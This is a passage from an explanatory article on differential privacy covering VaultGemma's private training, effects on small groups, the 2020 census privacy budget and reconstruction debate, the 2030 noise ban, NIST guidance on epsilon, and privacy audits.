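| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
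| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude that privately trained models now perform about as well as non-private models did five years earlier. That is slightly generous, since GPT-2 scores higher than VaultGemma on three of the six benchmarks reported for both models and has a higher average. On ARC-Challenge, VaultGemma does little better than guessing among four options. But privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2.

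The largest loss is in factual recall. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits what the model can learn from any one sequence, so the model can reliably learn only facts that occur in many sequences. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines the related problem of private models that make up facts.

VaultGemma's guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a whole document or person. It limits how much the result of training can change when a blank replaces one sequence. Preprocessing splits long documents into several sequences, and some documents occur up to seven times in the training data. For a document in seven sequences, group privacy guarantees only ε = 14, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of up to 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better where developers know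 which user each piece of data came from.

The developers also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. They took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while all the non-private Gemma models they tested did so at a detectable rate. The test covers only this kind of copying, but it suggests that VaultGemma reveals less than the ε = 2 guarantee permits.

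### Pretraining on public data

Most private training of large models avoids VaultGemma's drawbacks by starting from a model already trained without privacy on public data. Only the last stage, fine-tuning on the sensitive records, uses DP-SGD. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) describes results for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with only modest losses of accuracy, and Li and colleagues report that earlier work achieved good results for text at epsilons between 2 and 6. The model has already learned the language in pretraining, so it has less to learn in the private stage, which can use a smaller dataset. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the same approach to fine-tune a code-completion model on private code.

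Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini criticise this approach in *Position* (2022), questioning whether a model trained on text and images scraped from the web should count as private. Personal information can be on the web without the person's consent, and the privacy guarantee for fine-tuning does not cover it. They warn that calling such models "private" could harm people and damage public trust in differential privacy.

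They also doubt that the usual benchmarks measure what matters. Many of the image results come from fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, which contain everyday photographs much like those in public pretraining data. Medical scans or confidential records may have little in common with anything on the web, so pretraining may help less. Finally, the models that benefit most are often too large for people to run on their own devices. Using them can mean sending private data to another company, which could reduce privacy overall.

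The two sides are partly talking about different people's data. The theorem for the fine-tuning records holds whatever the base model was trained on, so a hospital can truthfully promise its patients ε = 2. It does not cover people whose data was in the pretraining set, and fine-tuning does not erase what the base model has memorised about them. The small losses in the fine-tuning results therefore come from protecting the hospital's patients, while VaultGemma's much larger losses come from trying to protect the pretraining data as well. Google's model card, *vaultgemma-1b*, suggests combining the two by fine-tuning VaultGemma on sensitive data in fields such as healthcare and finance. That would protect both datasets, but the fine-tuning would start from a weaker model. Tests on hospital records are still needed to show whether public pretraining helps as much there as it does on standard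 benchmarks.

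## How is epsilon chosen in practice, and what does it do to small groups?

Differential privacy hides a small group for the same reason it hides one person. Changing the records of g people alters the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(gε), so a group of far fewer than 1/ε people has little effect on what the curator publishes.

Suppose five of the hospital's 1,000 patients have a rare disease. At ε = 0.1 the factor is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, and the Laplace noise has a mean size of 10, twice the count, so the hospital would publish a negative number about 30% of the time. A better mechanism would not help much, because anyone who uses its output to guess whether five patients have the disease or none, and who makes both kinds of mistake equally often, must be wrong at least 38% of the time.

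At ε = 10 the factor is about 5 × 10^21, and the Laplace error averages 0.1 people, or 2% of the count. The count is now accurate enough to show the group clearly, but the guarantee no longer protects its members.

For a count of g people, the mean error from Laplace noise is 1/(gε) as a share of the group. A 10% error requires ε = 0.02 for a group of 500 and ε = 2 for a group of five, so an epsilon that gives an accurate count for a common disease can add enough noise to hide a rare one.

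### Rare cases in learning

The same limit applies to what a model can learn about a small group. Suppose g training examples come from a group whose correct label, 0 or 1, nobody could work out from other people's data, and both labels are equally likely. Switching the labels of all g examples gives two datasets that differ in g records. By the overlap bound for counts, a purely private learner labels a new member of the group correctly with probability at most

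e^(gε) / (1 + e^(gε)).

At ε = 0.1 this is 52.5% for a single example and 62% for five. It takes 22 examples to reach 90%.

Vitaly Feldman explained in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) why such cases can matter for overall accuracy. Many datasets have a few common kinds of case and a long tail of rare ones, some of which appear only once in the training data. A learner cannot tell whether an odd example is a mistake or the only example of a rare kind. If the tail is long enough, a kind that appears once among n examples makes up roughly 1/n of the population, so a learner that ignores it instead of memorising its label loses accuracy of that order. In Feldman's definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it is much more likely to predict that label when the example is in the training data than when it is not, and differential privacy limits this difference.

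For instance, suppose 2,000 of 10,000 training examples are each the only one of their kind, and those kinds together make up a fifth of the population. If nothing else in the data helps to predict their labels, a learner with ε = 0.1 gets at least 47.5% of that fifth wrong, which adds at least 9.5 percentage points to its overall error. A learner that memorises the examples could avoid all of this added error. Real rare cases usually resemble common ones somewhat, so the actual loss should be smaller.

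In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov trained models with DP-SGD on tasks such as guessing gender from photographs of faces. Accuracy fell most for under-represented groups, including people with darker skin. Where the non-private model was already less accurate for a group, privacy widened the gap. Noise adds to the effect of clipping because a batch contains too few examples from a rare group to outweigh the noise. In 2022, Amartya Sanyal, Yaxi Hu and Fanny Yang proved that on long-tailed data, a private learner with high overall accuracy must do badly on small subpopulations. They also found that a learner under strict privacy can treat groups more equally if its overall accuracy is lower.

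Those networks mostly learned from the private records alone. The bound above covers only what a model has to learn from the private data, and pretraining on public data can reduce that amount. In 2023 Leonard Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind privately fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers, including some for chest X-rays. Accuracy came within a few percentage points of non-private models, and the gaps between demographic groups in the medical classifiers were no larger than without privacy. This is encouraging for groups that the public data represents well, but public pretraining cannot help a model learn a fact that appears only in one patient's record.

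A larger model is a less promising remedy by itself. Under the 2025 scaling laws, the best private model for a given amount of computation is far smaller than the best non-private one. VaultGemma was trained from scratch at ε ≤ 2, and its performance dropped most on factual recall. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, reports that training large models on text or images at low epsilon is not yet practical.

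### How the Census Bureau set its budget

The US Census Bureau worked in the opposite direction from the theorems, first fixing the accuracy it needed and then looking for the smallest budget that would provide it. The first detailed release of the 2020 census was the redistricting data, which gives the population of every census block by race, ethnicity and voting age so that states can redraw electoral districts. An algorithm called TopDown added whole-number Gaussian noise to counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. It then worked downwards, adjusting the counts at each level to add up to those at the level above.

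In areas of about 500 people or more, the Census Bureau wanted the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group to be within five percentage points of the enumerated share at least 95% of the time. According to *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022), Bureau staff searched for the budget that each geographic level needed to meet this redistricting criterion when the other levels had no noise. They measured the budget by ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, which for Gaussian noise equals the average privacy loss. The search gave a total of 1.095. Demographers and other users then asked for more accuracy, and the final budget for data on persons was 2.56. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), a policy committee inside the Bureau controlled both the total and how it was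 divided.

The Bureau gave states 35% of the persons budget, block groups 31%, tracts 17%, counties 11%, blocks 4% and the nation 2.5%. The 4% for blocks is a ρ of about 0.1. Even if the Bureau had spent all of that on one set of block counts, the noise in each count would have had a standard deviation of about three people. That error is negligible in a county of 100,000 but not in the average block, which has about 40 residents.

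How the privacy budget is divided therefore affects whose figures are accurate. *Census TopDown* (2022) studied a simplified version of the algorithm and found that errors at higher geographic levels shrink sharply as they pass to lower ones. Giving most of the budget to the lowest levels may therefore be best for small areas, while figures for larger districts are most accurate when tracts get the largest share. Some figures received no noise, including state populations, which determine each state's number of seats in Congress.

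### What 19.61 means

The Bureau announced a total of ε = 19.61 at δ = 10^(−10), which on its face guarantees almost no privacy. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Bureau converted ρ to epsilon separately for persons (17.14) and housing units (2.47), then added the rounded results. For the same noise, adding the two values of ρ first and converting once gives 17.44, and the simple tail bound for Gaussian noise gives 18.2.

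Any such conversion discards information because it describes the whole guarantee by its behaviour at one tiny delta. Terada and colleagues instead calculated from ρ how well an attacker could tell two neighbouring datasets apart. The table compares their result with pure privacy at ε = 1. The last column estimates how well an attacker could do against the Gaussian noise, and agrees with simulations that Kifer and co-authors ran in 2022.

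| False alarm rate | Highest detection rate at ε = 1 | Highest rate under the census guarantee | Estimated rate for the census noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 70% | 49% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 95% | 74% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 96% | 84% |

With pure privacy at ε = 19.61, every bound would be practically 100%. The census guarantee is much stronger than that. By this measure, it matches pure privacy with an epsilon between about 2.9 and 4.3, depending on the false alarm rate. It is still weak protection against the attacker in the definition, who knows every record but one and would detect the last person's answer about three times in four at a 5% false alarm rate. Real attackers know much less, although the analysis leaves out anything they could learn from the figures published without noise.

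### Was the threat real?

From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau protected its block tables mainly by swapping, which exchanges the records of similar households in different places. It abandoned swapping after attacking its own 2010 tables. The Bureau used reconstruction, the same kind of attack that Dinur and Nissim had analysed in 2003, to produce a record for each of the 308.7 million residents. 46% of the reconstructed records matched a confidential record exactly on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The Bureau then linked the reconstructed records to commercial databases that contain names, and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

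Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2022 that the experiment had no control group. A block with many residents probably contains a 34-year-old woman, for example, so an invented record will often match a real resident. They simulated such records and concluded that chance would produce most of the reported matches. Guessing that a person belongs to the block's majority race is right about 75% of the time, which raises the same doubt about the identifications.

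John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, and many co-authors answered in 2023 with *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*. They reported that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect when age was grouped into 38 bands. They also reported that an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for the 3.4 million residents of those blocks who differed from their block's majority and were unique there.

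Chance can explain a good average match rate, but it can hardly explain this result, because guessing the majority gets every one of these people wrong. The critics' argument holds for most of the population, but the people at risk, about 1% of it, belong to the same small local groups whose counts noise distorts most. Neither experiment can settle whether protecting them justifies less accurate figures for everyone, which is a question of law and policy.

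### Why consistent tables are less accurate

Users of early test versions noticed that some published counts were much further from the truth than the noise alone could explain. The extra error came from adjusting the noisy counts afterwards so that none were negative and they all added up. The Bureau had to do this because its existing software needed microdata, a list of artificial individual records, and counts made from such a list always meet both conditions.

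Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2021), in *An Uncertainty Principle is a Price of Privacy-Preserving Microdata*, proved that no private algorithm can avoid this cost. Suppose a county has 1,000 blocks and a minority of seven people who all live in one of them. The curator adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to each block count and to the county total. Every number is then off by one person on average, but about half of the empty blocks have negative counts, and there are two obvious ways to repair them:

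- Replace negative counts with zero. An empty block then has half a person on average, and the county appears to have about 500 minority residents instead of seven.
- Keep the noisy total and find the closest non-negative counts that add up to it. This lowers every block by about 4.7 people before setting negatives to zero. The block where the seven live keeps two or three of them, and the rest turn up in blocks that have none.

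The proof is a packing argument. An accurate algorithm must usually report a positive count for a block where m members of the group live. By group privacy, the probability that it reports a positive count for that block when the group does not exist must be at least e^(−mε) times as large. With d blocks, there are d chances of a false count, and no negative errors cancel these in the total. So if the total's typical error is always of order 1/ε, some block's error must reach order log(d)/ε on some dataset. If instead every block's error is of order 1/ε, the total's error can reach order d/ε. Under zero-concentrated privacy, the log d factor in the block error becomes √(log d).

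These penalties fall mainly on sparse tables, where small groups are. When all the counts are large, noise rarely makes one negative, so the adjustment changes little. In 2023 the Bureau also released the noisy counts from before the adjustment. These are unbiased, and researchers can add them up themselves.

### The 2030 census

Current policy rules out differential privacy for the 2030 census. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order dated 4 June, forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion" in any statistical product. They are to prefer coarsening, such as rounding or merging categories, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts swapping and synthetic data as noise too, which also rules out the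 swapping used for the 2010 census. Data already published will not change. The Bureau plans to release demonstration data for public comment in mid-2027, so it has not settled on a method.

Supporters of the ban think noise made the census untrustworthy. Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a policy organisation founded by the current White House budget director, wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction", as Columbia Gorge News reports. The Bureau now calls the order a positive shift, but acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups. Abowd predicts in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that coarsening will cut detail "drastically" and that the redistricting data will need a complete redesign. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines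 argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that banning noise does not remove the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

The mathematics supports Desfontaines on this point. Rounding involves no randomness, so it gives no differential privacy. If a hospital rounds to the nearest ten and an attacker knows of 124 diabetics besides Alice, a published 120 means that she does not have diabetes and a published 130 means that she does. The reconstruction theorem also applies to errors that aren't random, so enough rounded tables can reveal the data, just as enough slightly noisy ones can. The protection therefore has to come from publishing fewer tables with broader categories. A minority of seven people is then counted only as part of a larger area or a group called "other". Abowd and his co-authors had tested incomplete forms of suppression on the 2010 data and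 found that the forms that partly blocked reconstruction made the tables useless for redistricting.

Two other developments could change what needs protecting. A rule proposed on 10 September 2026 would drop race and ethnicity from the 2030 census questionnaire. The Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026), a statement by an industry group that opposes the rule, says this would be the first time since 1790. In early 2026, a court dismissed a lawsuit against the 2020 census methods. Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs refiled without their challenge to differential privacy.

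### Guidance on choosing epsilon

The main official guidance in the United States is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in final form in March 2025. It sets no binding limit on epsilon. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes its advice on epsilon as loose starting points, and Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidelines, said in NIST's announcement that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". The guidelines treat epsilon as one of several choices that determine what a guarantee means. The others include the variant of differential privacy and the unit of privacy, meaning whose data or how much of it counts as one record.

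NIST (2023) was more specific in a draft circulated for comment, which has since been superseded. It described ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting, noted that many deployments used values up to 20, and warned that larger values do not always protect people in practice. It also considered the unit of privacy more important in many ways than epsilon. In its example, a coffee shop sells 632 lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. A guarantee that covers each purchase separately hides any single latte but does not hide that this customer buys lattes often.

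The draft also shows that a converted epsilon can easily mislead. A guarantee of ρ = 0.1 corresponds to ε = 1.45 at δ = 10^(−2) and to ε = 4.39 at δ = 10^(−20), so a publisher can report an epsilon about a third as large for the same noise by choosing a larger delta. The draft therefore recommends reporting the original parameters as well.

Practitioners' rules of thumb vary widely. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) gave typical values from 0.001 to 20, and five of them favoured 4 or less. *How to DP-fy Your Data* calls guarantees strong up to ε = 1 and reasonable up to 10, and says the formal guarantee is empty above that. The "reasonable" tier is hard to justify from the definition, which guarantees almost no privacy at ε = 10. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that publishers may use the label "differentially private" to suggest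 a protection that their ε doesn't provide. People who defend large values usually point to measurements of how much information a system leaks in practice.

### What privacy audits measure

An audit attacks a mechanism and records how often the attack works. The auditor picks a target record, runs the mechanism many times with it and many times without it, and tries to tell from each output which dataset produced it. Pure privacy limits the detection rate to e^ε times the false alarm rate, so the mechanism's true epsilon must satisfy

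ε ≥ ln(detection rate / false alarm rate),

apart from statistical uncertainty. Applied to the estimated rates for the census noise at 5% false alarms, this gives ln(0.74/0.05) ≈ 2.7.

An audit is a good way to find mistakes. If the measured value exceeds the developers' claimed epsilon, after allowing for delta, the software has a bug or the claim uses the wrong notion of neighbouring datasets. A low value is much weaker evidence that the claim is correct, because the formula gives only a lower bound on epsilon, and a better attack could raise that bound.

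The number of runs also limits the lower bound an audit can place on ε. Suppose an auditor runs a mechanism 1,000 times with the target record and 1,000 times without it, and the attack never makes a mistake. At 95% confidence for each rate, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3% and the detection rate as low as 99.7%, so the audit can establish only that ε is at least 5.8, even if the mechanism publishes the record in full.

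An attack's average accuracy hides the cases that matter most for small groups. If an attack identifies 1% of participants with certainty and does no better than a coin flip on the rest, its overall accuracy is 50.5%, which looks harmless. The exposed 1% are likely to be the unusual people whose records a model has to memorise. An auditor can target such records but has to guess in advance which ones they are, whereas the formal guarantee covers everyone.

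Measured leakage also doesn't add up the way epsilon does. In the sickle cell example, an audit of either exact count alone might find no leakage if the attacker knows little about the other patients, but the two counts together expose Mr X.
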